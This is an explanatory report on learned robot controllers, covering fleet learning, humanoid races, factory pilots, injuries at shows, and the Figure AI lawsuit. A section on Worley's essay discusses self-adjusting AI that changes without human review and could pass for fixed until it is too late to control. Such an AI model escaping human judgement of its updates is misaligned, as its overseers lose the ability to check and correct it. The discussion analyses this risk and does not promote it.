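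The benefit also depends on how good the recovery policy is. On Ant, 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. On another simulated robot, a poor recovery policy caused about three times as many falls as having none, so engineers should test the policy before a learner relies on it. They may also have to keep it after training, because on the Go1 it still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training, and a robot shipped without it would be less safe than the one tested.

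### Making coffee and folding laundry

Reinforcement learning on hardware is most advanced on robot arms. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence first trained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The model then practised each task while people labelled the outcomes and sometimes took over to correct mistakes.

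A second model learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Suppose it predicts 300, and 50 steps later it predicts 290. Normal progress would have left 250, so the robot has wasted 40 steps and the advantage of its actions is −40. During training, the policy receives an extra input that labels each action by whether its advantage is high enough. When the robot works, the software sets this input to the high-advantage label. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them.

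On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These long runs are better evidence of usefulness than a single successful attempt, but they provide little evidence about rare accidents. Practice and retraining happened in separate rounds, so engineers could test each new version before using it.

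### Fleets that share one policy

In *fleet learning*, many robots send their records to a central computer, which trains one policy and sends it back to all of them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots. The policy learned first from human demonstrations and corrections, then only from the robots' own actions.

When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the run. It searches successful runs, including those of other robots, for similar moments and trains more often on what the robots did then, which gives it more practice in the situations where robots fail. Copying recent successes is also closely related to reinforcement learning. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, failed runs drop out of the formula for improving the policy, and the remaining terms make successful actions more probable.

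The trained policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials across five tasks. Each task had 120 trials, run on two robots that had not supplied training data. For packaging phones, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. With two failures in 120 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

People still had to label outcomes and reset the scenes, but they no longer had to demonstrate corrections. Each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so a fleet of 96 needed around 24 labels and resets a minute. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The training system restarted the affected robot's software while the others continued, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

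The labels record only success or failure. If a robot packs a phone correctly but swings its elbow close to someone's face, the attempt counts as a success, and the software can send that movement to every robot in the fleet.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, used 16 two-armed robots to restock groceries, make tea and pack shoes. After four hours of practice (about 60 robot-hours), the robots' average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy that only copied demonstrations. Training on older records with the same method had already produced an average of 0.88, so the new practice added 0.07.

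The central computer sent new weights to the robots every 50 training steps. Operators could take over when a robot made a mistake, and the training method discouraged large departures from an earlier policy. However, the published procedure includes no step for testing new weights before sending them to the robots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

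Boston Dynamics, by contrast, tests each update in simulation and on its internal fleet before customers receive it. One simulated test makes the floor increasingly slippery to find the point where the robot can no longer walk reliably.

Even this process can miss a small deterioration. If a Spot falls once in 400 hours, the internal fleet has about five falls a week. A doubling of that rate would probably be noticeable within a week or two, but a 20% increase would take about 20 weeks to distinguish from chance. A robot that updates its policy during a four-hour training session can't be tested on hardware for that long between updates.

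### Is a self-adjusting system more dangerous?

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, AI safety writer Gordon Worley argues that closed-loop systems, which adjust themselves to feedback, are more dangerous than open-loop systems, which cannot. An open-loop system can carry out a plan, but someone else has to improve it, so a person can judge each improvement. A closed-loop system can observe its results and improve without anyone judging the changes. Worley proposes restricting AI that can change its behaviour without a training process that involves a person, and guesses that a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer. He is mainly concerned with threats to humanity's survival, but the reasoning also applies to smaller harms.

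The argument fails for a walking robot if it is about the control loop, because a robot with a frozen policy needs the loop's feedback to stay upright, and that feedback doesn't change the tested weights.

The argument is much stronger for the learning loop. In Wang and colleagues' fleet, people judged attempts and corrected mistakes, but nobody decided whether each new set of weights was fit to use. People can define what counts as improvement by labelling attempts, but the labels don't show what else has changed, such as how hard the robot now pushes.

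Worley raises five objections to his own proposal, and most of them have a counterpart in robotics:

- **No real system is completely open-loop.** A ban on feedback would cover every useful robot, so a workable rule would have to specify which changes need human approval.
- **Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop.** A robot with a frozen policy cannot retrain itself, and neither can a computer that only trains on stored logs. Once they exchange logs and new weights automatically, together they can.
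- **A system can be open at one level and closed at another.** *VLRLA* (2026) keeps a robot's weights fixed but gives the policy a growing record of its past actions and rewards. The robot gets better at tasks with practice, so testing the weights alone doesn't establish how it will behave later.
- **A closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it is too late to control.** Inspectors could detect changed weights by comparing them with the approved copy, but they would also have to check the robot's stored experience.
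- **People will still improve open-loop systems, which can become dangerous too.** Boston Dynamics' engineers approve each release, but they could still approve a policy with a fault that their tests missed.

A commenter on Worley's essay points out that factories have used adaptive controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers limit how fast, how far and in which direction these controllers can change a process. The commenter thinks any rule about human involvement should start from that experience.

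This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but only part of it applies to legged robots. Engineers usually know the safe range of a valve or a temperature, but nobody knows the safe range of an individual weight in a walking policy, so limits on learning, like SLowRL's, cannot guarantee safe movement. Limits on movement are closer to the industrial practice. Google's tilt threshold of about 15° applied regardless of what the robot had learned, and a safety filter can check a frozen policy's commands in the same way. A factory controller can often hold a valve at its limit, but a robot at its tilt limit still needs a recovery policy that works.

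Another commenter objects that Worley's proposal makes AI safer by making it less capable, and Worley accepts that this is its purpose. For walking robots, the main drawback may be delay. In Boston Dynamics' learning loop, people already approve each release, and Spot still became less likely to fall on slippery floors.

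## What these robots can do so far

The best-known results come from races on prepared tracks and closed roads, where the fastest humanoids now beat the best human times. Public tests of these robots rarely include slippery floors.

### Running

In August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds still stands because the robots competed in their own categories, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out. Sources differ on the previous year's best time. OhMyGeek!'s *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros* (2026) gives Tiangong's winning time as 21.50 seconds, while Global Times puts the best time at "over 12 seconds".

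| Race in 2026 | Robot | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |
| 400 m | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s |
| 1,500 m | Tiangong | 2 min 21.64 s | 10.6 m/s |
| Half marathon | Lightning | 50 min 26 s | 7.0 m/s |

Unlike human runners, the Tiangong robots did not slow down much between 400 and 1,500 metres. Motors don't tire as muscles do, but they heat up and drain the battery, and both problems matter more over 21 km. People's Daily's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026) describes teams using liquid and air to cool the joints to about 60 °C and swapping batteries in under ten seconds.

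The sprinting robots could not stop safely. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) describes how the robot lost its balance and crashed after a 9.39-second run. After an 8.86-second run, Tiangong Ultra hit the padding beyond the finish line and fell, and a small fire broke out in its torso. At 11.6 m/s, even perfect braking on a surface with a friction coefficient of 1 takes almost 7 metres. Hitting a wall at that speed is equivalent to hitting the ground after a fall of about 7 metres.

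It is unclear whether an operator steered Tiangong Ultra in the sprint, but its developers trained it to run in simulation. To prepare it for the half marathon in April, they ran tens of thousands of virtual robots for a combined 27,300 hours. One graphics card would simulate that much running in about 15 hours at the estimated speed of NVIDIA's training run for Spot.

The phone maker Honor won that half marathon with a humanoid called Lightning, which beat the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds by almost seven minutes. The winner ran in autonomous navigation mode, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Another Lightning, steered by remote control, finished faster, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2 to encourage autonomy, so its official time was about 58 minutes. That robot crashed into a barricade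 less than 200 metres from the finish, and people had to help it up. The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026) describes other robots that tripped over kerbs, overheated until they smoked, or veered off course when a buggy passed.

According to Caras y Caretas' *Sorprendente* (2026), 47 of the 102 teams finished the race, 18 autonomously and 29 by remote control. About 40% of the robots, or roughly 41, raced autonomously. About 44% of these finished, compared with 48% of the remote-controlled robots. Because the rates are similar, steering does not seem to have been the main obstacle, although stronger teams may have been more likely to try autonomy. Navigation was also easier than on an ordinary street because the robots started at least 30 seconds apart.

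### Rough ground and contests against people

Four-legged robots have done better than humanoids on rough ground. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich sent a robot called ANYmal up a mountain path near the city. It climbed 120 metres in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes faster than the estimate for human hikers. The policy was trained in simulation and chose the robot's steps but not its route. It combined a map of the terrain with what the robot could sense through its legs, so the robot could keep walking when snow or plants made the map inaccurate.

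Indoor floors can still cause unexpected problems for walking robots. A robot from Fauna Robotics walked well on almost every surface but tripped on a textured carpet with extremely high friction. The company then bought a collection of carpets for its office, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*.

Drones were early to reach champion level in contests against people. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone with a policy trained in simulation, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It used only its own camera and inertial sensor, but it knew the gate positions in advance. It lost eight races because of collisions and two because it was slower. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former world champions at a race in Abu Dhabi.

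In racket sports, a robot has to respond to an opponent who decides where the ball goes. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, an arm mounted on rails, won 13 of 29 matches in a 2024 study. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against advanced ones. In 2025, ETH Zurich researchers gave an ANYmal an arm and a badminton racket, and trained one policy to control the legs and the arm. The robot kept up rallies of up to ten shots with people.

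### Work in factories and homes

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced results from a pilot on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, Apptronik's humanoid, took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a success rate of 96%. After several weeks of additional training, a model called Gemini Robotics 2.5 turned camera images and instructions into the robot's movements.

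If each pick has a 96% chance of success, a shift of 1,000 picks will include 40 failures on average. If the failures are independent, most shifts will have between 28 and 52. Forty failures in an eight-hour shift is an average of one every 12 minutes, and a worker who needs a minute to fix each one will spend 40 minutes on them. The robot would pick all ten parts for a tray correctly on the first try only $0.96^{10} \approx 66\%$ of the time.

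It is unclear from the reports whether the 96% refers to single picks or whole trays of ten. If it refers to trays, about four of the 100 trays in that shift would be wrong. Putting the wrong bracket in a tray is also more serious than dropping one, because the wrong bracket could end up in a car, while a drop delays the work by a few seconds.

Reducing errors to one per 1,000 picks would require a success rate of 99.9%. Kanishka Rao of DeepMind expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, adds that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy at particular jobs and a broad range of abilities. China's first national standards for humanoids, due to take effect in April 2027, set a 90% success rate for picking up rigid objects with one arm, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*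 (2026). A robot that just met that standard would fail on 100 of every 1,000 picks.

BMW's pilot in South Carolina gives better evidence of endurance. Over ten months in 2025, Figure 02, a humanoid from the California company Figure, positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* includes these figures but no failure rate. The robot averaged about one part every 50 seconds, slower than the rate of about one every 29 seconds needed for 1,000 picks in eight hours.

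Success rates fall when the tasks vary more. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists DeepMind's results for the previous model, released in July 2026. Apollo picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a more dexterous pair of hands, its success rate was 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% for screwing one in. DeepMind reports success rates 30% to 100% higher for version 2.5, depending on the task. If those are relative gains, the success rate for screwing in a bulb would now be between 47% and 72%.

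In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not trained in. The tasks included folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. With a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, the robots completed 9%.

Much of this skill with objects comes from human demonstrations rather than trial and error. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* puts the number of demonstrations at hundreds for each task. Physical Intelligence's espresso-making robots also began with demonstrations. According to Epoch AI, most industrial robots in use follow scripted routines or a remote operator rather than learned behavior. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes robots in general in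 similar terms.

### A general language model controlling a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine general-purpose language models on a simulated Unitree G1. For each of ten tasks, each model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, with different lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

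The language models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it upright, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Anthropic found in July 2026 that current language models mostly fail when they have to drive a humanoid's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

Astra succeeded in all 40 of its attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor and walking to a goal around packages, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together put five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts. Whenever the robot succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment with a fragile dish,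 seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been told that it could break.

The overall score therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. This was also true of RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks where the earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first. It did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but poorly on those that needed precise movements. Understanding Robots points out that a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

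Speed is another limit. GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Better software around the model can reduce the delay. In a test on physical arms, the research group Robocurve let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once instead of waiting for a new response before each movement. The same model then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still very slow for this task.

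### How many humanoids there are

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional service use (Reuters, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). China produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects to produce over 100,000 in the full year, according to an industry ministry official cited by Global Times (2026).

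Growth explains part of the difference, since the Chinese figure covers a later period. But 40,000 in six months is an annual rate more than 11 times the federation's total, and the two figures also measure different things:

- **Buyers.** The federation leaves out consumer and military humanoids and classifies medical robots separately. A Unitree R1 bought by a hobbyist would not count.
- **Definition.** It counts only robots that look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people. They do not need legs.
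- **Production and sales.** A factory's output includes robots that are still in stock or that the manufacturer keeps for its own use.

Neither figure shows how many humanoids do useful work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies that use them to generate training data. She said carmakers' pilots involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots per plant. By comparison, companies installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025.

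### Why movement is ahead

In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University explains why robots are better at running races than doing laundry. Balancing while running is hard, but the track is predictable and the goal stays the same. A shirt in the laundry may be inside out or tangled with a towel, and it changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

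The difference also affects training, because cloth is harder to simulate than a flat track, and "neatly folded" is harder to score than speed.

The robots' judgement around people has been tested much less than their ability to run or handle objects. In the Beijing half marathon, the robots and human runners used adjacent courses. BMW installed extra safety barriers and partitions for its pilot. In homes, where barriers are impractical, the robot company 1X lets owners of its NEO humanoid book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks.

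## How learned controllers fail and injure people

Most injuries reported in the news happened at shows where a small humanoid danced or did martial arts close to the audience. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) quotes a Chinese amusement-park manager as saying that anyone who can afford a robot can start such a show, because the remote control takes almost no experience to use. The table lists six cases from that article, Futurism and Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026).

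| Date and place | What happened | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, science museum in Xiangyang | A Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face | Four lost teeth, three stitches |
| Late 2025 | A G1 copying a man's martial-arts moves kicked him in the groin | Not described |
| Early 2026, a show in China | A G1 fell, thrashed and hit a man's nose | Bleeding, possible fracture |
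| February 2026, shopping centre in Chengdu | A 1.6 m humanoid left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator | Bruising |
| March 2026, festival in Shanxi | A dancing G1 hit a child with its arm | Not described |
| June 2026, amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang | A humanoid, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen | Pain, no serious injury |

The published accounts contain no logs from the robots, so matching a case to a cause means comparing videos and witness statements with what is known about these controllers.

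### A reward that leaves people out

After a fall, a get-up policy reads the robot's tilt and joint angles and outputs target angles that bring it back to its feet. The reward determines how rough the movement is. Suppose training costs 1 point for every second on the ground and scores nothing else. A violent get-up that takes 2 seconds scores −2 and a gentle one that takes 4 seconds scores −4, so the policy learns the violent one. If engineers add a penalty $p$ for thrashing, the gentle version wins only when

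$$-2 - p < -4, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 2.$$

With a penalty of 1.5, the violent get-up scores −3.5, which is still the better score. Discounting later negative rewards narrows the gap but doesn't change the order. Real reward functions usually include penalties for torque and jerky movement, but engineers tend to set them with gears and motors in mind, so they may be too small to protect a person's face.

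Engineers could also penalise hitting a person, but then the simulator needs people in it. Suppose someone is within reach in 1% of simulated falls, and the violent get-up hits them half the time. A penalty of $C$ points per hit then lowers the average score per fall by $0.005\,C$, so $C$ has to exceed 400 to outweigh the 2 points that the violent movement saves. A policy that can sense people could learn to be gentle only when someone is close. Without that information, it has to be gentle after every fall or risk hitting someone each time.

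The nose injury may be an example of this. A man who appeared to be the operator tried to catch a toppling G1, and its flailing limbs hit him when it reached the ground. Eren Chen, who shared the video, blamed reinforcement learning policies that make the robot do "whatever it takes" to stand up again. According to Futurism, Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, a Unitree competitor, which would give him a reason to blame the design. He gave no evidence that he had seen Unitree's reward.

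His explanation is plausible, since G1s often thrash in other videos of falls. But a walking policy that was still running after the fall could produce much the same motion, because it would keep moving the joints to correct a huge tilt while the feet had nothing to push against. The video doesn't show which policy was in control.

### A situation outside the training range

A neural network produces an output for any input. If the robot's tilt and joint angles are unlike anything in training, the policy still outputs a full set of target angles, with nothing to mark them as unreliable, and the joint controllers carry them out. This is a particular problem after a fall, because simulated runs usually end when the robot goes down, so a policy for walking or dancing is trained on hardly any data from a robot lying on the floor.

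NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a likely case at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026. Seconds into its performance, a robot tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks while the performers backed away. NDTV attributes the fall to confusion caused by the number of people. That is doubtful if the robot was following a recorded routine, since such policies often have no camera input. The robot may have kicked simply because the recording kept playing and the policy kept tracking it from the ground.

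In August 2026, Unitree's "Superman" robot ran past the finish line in practice and hit an electrical box, Landymore reports in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026). This may reflect another gap in training, since a policy rewarded for speed on a straight track may get little practice at braking. Even a robot well trained to brake would have needed several metres to stop.

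### Searching for disturbances that topple a robot

Some failures occur well inside the range that engineers trained for. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, looked for them by training a second network, an *adversary*, to make the four-legged ANYmal fall. At each step the adversary receives the robot's readings and chooses a disturbance within realistic limits. The walking policy stays frozen while PPO trains the adversary with the reward

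$$r_t = -1 + c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1,\; 0\right).$$

The −1 is a penalty for each step in which the robot has not yet failed. The value $g_z$ is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, and $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are its roll and pitch rates. The sum counts motor torques $\tau_j$ above their limits. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are weights. A further penalty keeps the disturbances smooth, because real sensor errors rarely jump back and forth between extremes.

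The researchers first attacked a simple policy walking on flat ground in simulation. The adversary could push the trunk with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. For comparison, the researchers ran four standard tests within the same limits, including steady pushes, maximum pushes in random directions and brief shoves. The standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary toppled the robot every time.

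A run of 1,000 trials without a failure suggests a failure rate below about 0.3% for randomly chosen pushes. That estimate may well be accurate, because random sampling almost never finds the few sequences that topple the robot. People aren't much better at finding them. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics toppled the simulated robot by joystick in the five minutes each was given. The fastest of the three needed 4.0 seconds on average, while an adversary slowed to human speed needed 1.38 seconds.

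Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger policy, which had controlled walking robots in caves during DARPA's Subterranean Challenge and rarely failed in the field. On the real ANYmal, the adversary could alter the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s and the orientation reading by up to 3°. The robot lost its balance, and the researchers ended the test before it hit the floor. With orientation errors of at most 2°, it stayed up. In simulation, no single disturbance among bad commands, false orientation readings and small pushes on the feet toppled the robot, but any two together did.

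ANYmal's own orientation estimate was off by almost 3° at times on a flat indoor floor, so errors of this size do occur. To cause the same fall, however, they would have to come in the right order while the operator steered badly. The experiment proves that the weakness exists on a real robot, but we can't infer from it how often the weakness would affect a robot at work.

Domain randomisation helped but did not solve the problem. One policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons still failed when an adversary chose the pushes within the same limit. Each push was within the training range, but the sequence had almost never occurred in training.

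Retraining against the adversary worked better. The researchers added it to the simulation with a probability of 5%, and afterwards a new adversary could not topple the cave-walking policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The policy's walking accuracy hardly changed. But retraining fixes only the weaknesses the search found. When the first adversary could push the simple policy only to one side, the retrained version fell when pushed to the other. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies selective adversarial training to humanoid movements.

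The adversary's reward also affected which failures the researchers found. When they rewarded it for lowering the walking policy's score, it made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. A good walking score is therefore a poor measure of safety. By changing the reward, the researchers also found cases in which the robot hit its own leg or overloaded a knee. Searching for movements that hit a bystander would require simulating one.

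### A policy that cannot sense the person

The simple policy in that experiment received 48 numbers, which covered only its commands and the robot's own body. The cave-walking policy also received 208 terrain heights and a short history. None of these inputs identifies a person. A child next to the robot would appear in the terrain heights as raised ground at most. The simple policy's inputs would not change until the robot touched the child, so until then the robot would move as it would in an empty space.

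In Urumqi, a boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and its foot hit him in the abdomen. Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. If that figure is for a steady push, it is a poor guide to the force of a kick, which depends on how quickly the body stops the foot. For example, a leg with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 5 m/s exerts an average of 500 newtons if it stops in 0.02 seconds.

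The dancing G1 in Shanxi fits the same pattern, since a routine swings the arm at a set moment wherever the audience is. A camera helps only if software uses its images to change or stop the movement. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, identifies collision avoidance using several kinds of sensor as a main research trend.

The Chengdu robot must have had at least two problems, because it left its planned path and did not stop when it reached the crowd. 中国新闻周刊 gives no cause, but a drifting position estimate, a faulty part or a wrong command could have taken it off the path.

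### Mechanical and sensor faults

A sensor fault can produce a violent movement even if the policy works perfectly. Suppose the stiffness of a G1's knee is set to 300 N·m/rad. If the knee's encoder suddenly reads 0.3 rad (17°) too low or too high, the joint controller demands an extra

$$300 \times 0.3 = 90\ \text{N·m},$$

which is the knee's maximum torque. The joint controller runs faster than the policy, so the leg can start to kick before the network has processed the bad reading. A fault in the inertial unit acts more slowly. The policy sees a tilt that isn't there, leans the other way to correct it, and may tip the robot over.

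With a mechanical fault, the sensor readings are right but the body no longer responds as it did in training. If a gear slips, the joint lags behind its target, and the policy may command more and more movement until the gear catches again.

There is no public evidence of a broken part in any of the six injuries. Landymore describes a humanoid whose hip gave off a burst of sparks during sprint practice in Beijing, but the robot had already hit a padded wall and fallen, so the crash probably caused the damage.

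### An operator's error or delay

At a show, the operator typically selects a move and the policy carries it out, just as accurately if the operator has timed a kick badly. The operator also has little time to intervene. If they take 0.25 seconds to react and the robot's foot moves at 5 m/s, the foot travels 1.25 metres before they respond, nearly the full height of a G1. The operator therefore has to keep people back before the kick begins.

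In the clearest case, the Xiangyang injury, the museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. A museum official said the operator was a full-time employee of a technology company who was still in training and rehearsal. The injured person's family asked several times for proof of the operator's qualifications and training and received none. According to 中国新闻周刊, there was no barrier or cordon, and nobody was assigned to watch the crowd.

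Operator error may also explain the kick in Urumqi, but the evidence is thinner. The boy's parent said that the park's manager was controlling the robot, according to HK01's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地*, which cites the newspaper Dahe Daily. 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) reports that someone at the park hung up when the newspaper called, and that two city offices gave no account. The park posted videos of the robot wearing an apology sign that jokingly blamed its martial-arts master. If the parent is right, a person started the kick while children were standing nearby, and the robot had no way to detect them.

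In the motion-copying accident, the injured man was also the operator, because the robot was copying his movements. Such systems always have some delay. If the robot kicks 0.3 seconds after the person does, someone moving at 1.5 m/s has travelled 45 cm in that time and may have stepped into the kick. The actual delay isn't public, and it may not have mattered, since the man was standing close enough for the robot to kick him.

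The amusement-park manager quoted by 中国新闻周刊 has rules to prevent such accidents. Only four trained people operate the robots, a second employee watches for danger, and staff clear the area before any large movement. He said operators don't know what counts as compliance, because the industry has no common standard and everyone relies on self-discipline.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, has made the most serious allegations about a humanoid meant for factories and homes. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

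According to Gruendel's complaint, which Landymore summarises in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Figure 02 moved at "super-human speed" in impact tests and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

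According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint also says that Figure's robots could not reliably detect people, that employees stood near them without the required barriers or training, and that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. It accuses Figure of dropping a certification for the emergency stop and of removing a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Gruendel says the company had no system for reporting incidents when he joined in 2024.

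Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he received a raise and a positive review weeks before his dismissal, and that the company told him at the time it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. As of early December 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

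The force measurements, if accurate, show how badly the robot could hurt someone, but not how likely it is to hit them. The refrigerator incident is more relevant to likelihood, although "malfunction" could mean a failed sensor, a software error or a policy in an unfamiliar situation. Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination, so a court could decide why he lost his job without deciding whether the robots were safe.

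### Why there is no injury rate

An injury rate cannot be calculated, because neither the number of injuries nor the number of hours that robots spend near people is available. Public records of incidents depend largely on press coverage. AI Incident Database's *Humanoid Robot Identified as Likely Unitree G1 Reportedly Kicked Boy* (2026), the entry for the Urumqi kick, is a collection of news articles about it. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, gives an AI-generated summary of Gruendel's claims.

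The press is more likely to cover accidents that someone filmed. Video of a robot kicking someone at a show can spread around the world in a day, but a bruised hand in a factory may be recorded only in the company's files. The Xiangyang injury attracted wide attention only in August 2026, nine months after it happened.

The injury rate also depends on how many hours the robots operated, which is unknown. If 1,000 show robots each performed for 100 hours during the eight months covered by the table, the six injuries would amount to 6 per 100,000 hours. With 10,000 robots, the rate would be 0.6, or 6 again if only one injury in ten reached the press. The trend is also uncertain. 中国新闻周刊 cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to over 10 billion in 2026, so the number of injuries could double even if each hour of use became safer.

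Even if today's pilots record no injuries, the true injury rate will remain very uncertain. Figure 02 worked for about 1,250 hours at BMW. If it injured nobody in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every 400 hours, or about five per full-time working year. BMW had also put up extra barriers, so a clean record there would be weak evidence that a robot is safe in a kitchen.

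## Why stopping a balancing robot is hard

Most factory machines have a red button that cuts the power to the motors. This is enough to safely stop a robot arm bolted to the floor. When the current stops, springs clamp brakes onto the joints, and the arm holds its position even with a load in its gripper. Safety engineers call this a *safe state*, meaning a state the machine can stay in without power or working software.

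A standing humanoid has no safe state of this kind. If the power goes off and the joints have brakes, the robot goes rigid and topples. Without brakes, its knees give way and it collapses in an uncontrolled direction.

A person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a button, while a safety system triggers a *protective stop* when someone comes too close or it detects a fault. Either can cut the power at once, which standards call a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a halt before losing power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. Cutting the power at once is still right for a robot already on the floor, such as the thrashing G1 that hit a man's nose.

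### How hard a falling robot hits

Take a 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. Its potential energy is

$$E = mgh = 70 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 620\ \text{J},$$

as much as a 7 kg bowling ball has 9 metres up.

To estimate the speed of the fall, treat the robot as a uniform rod of length $L = 1.7$ m that pivots about its feet. The rod's centre drops by $L/2$, and that energy becomes rotation:

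$$mg\,\frac{L}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3}mL^2\,\omega^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\text{top}} = \omega L = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7.1\ \text{m/s}.$$

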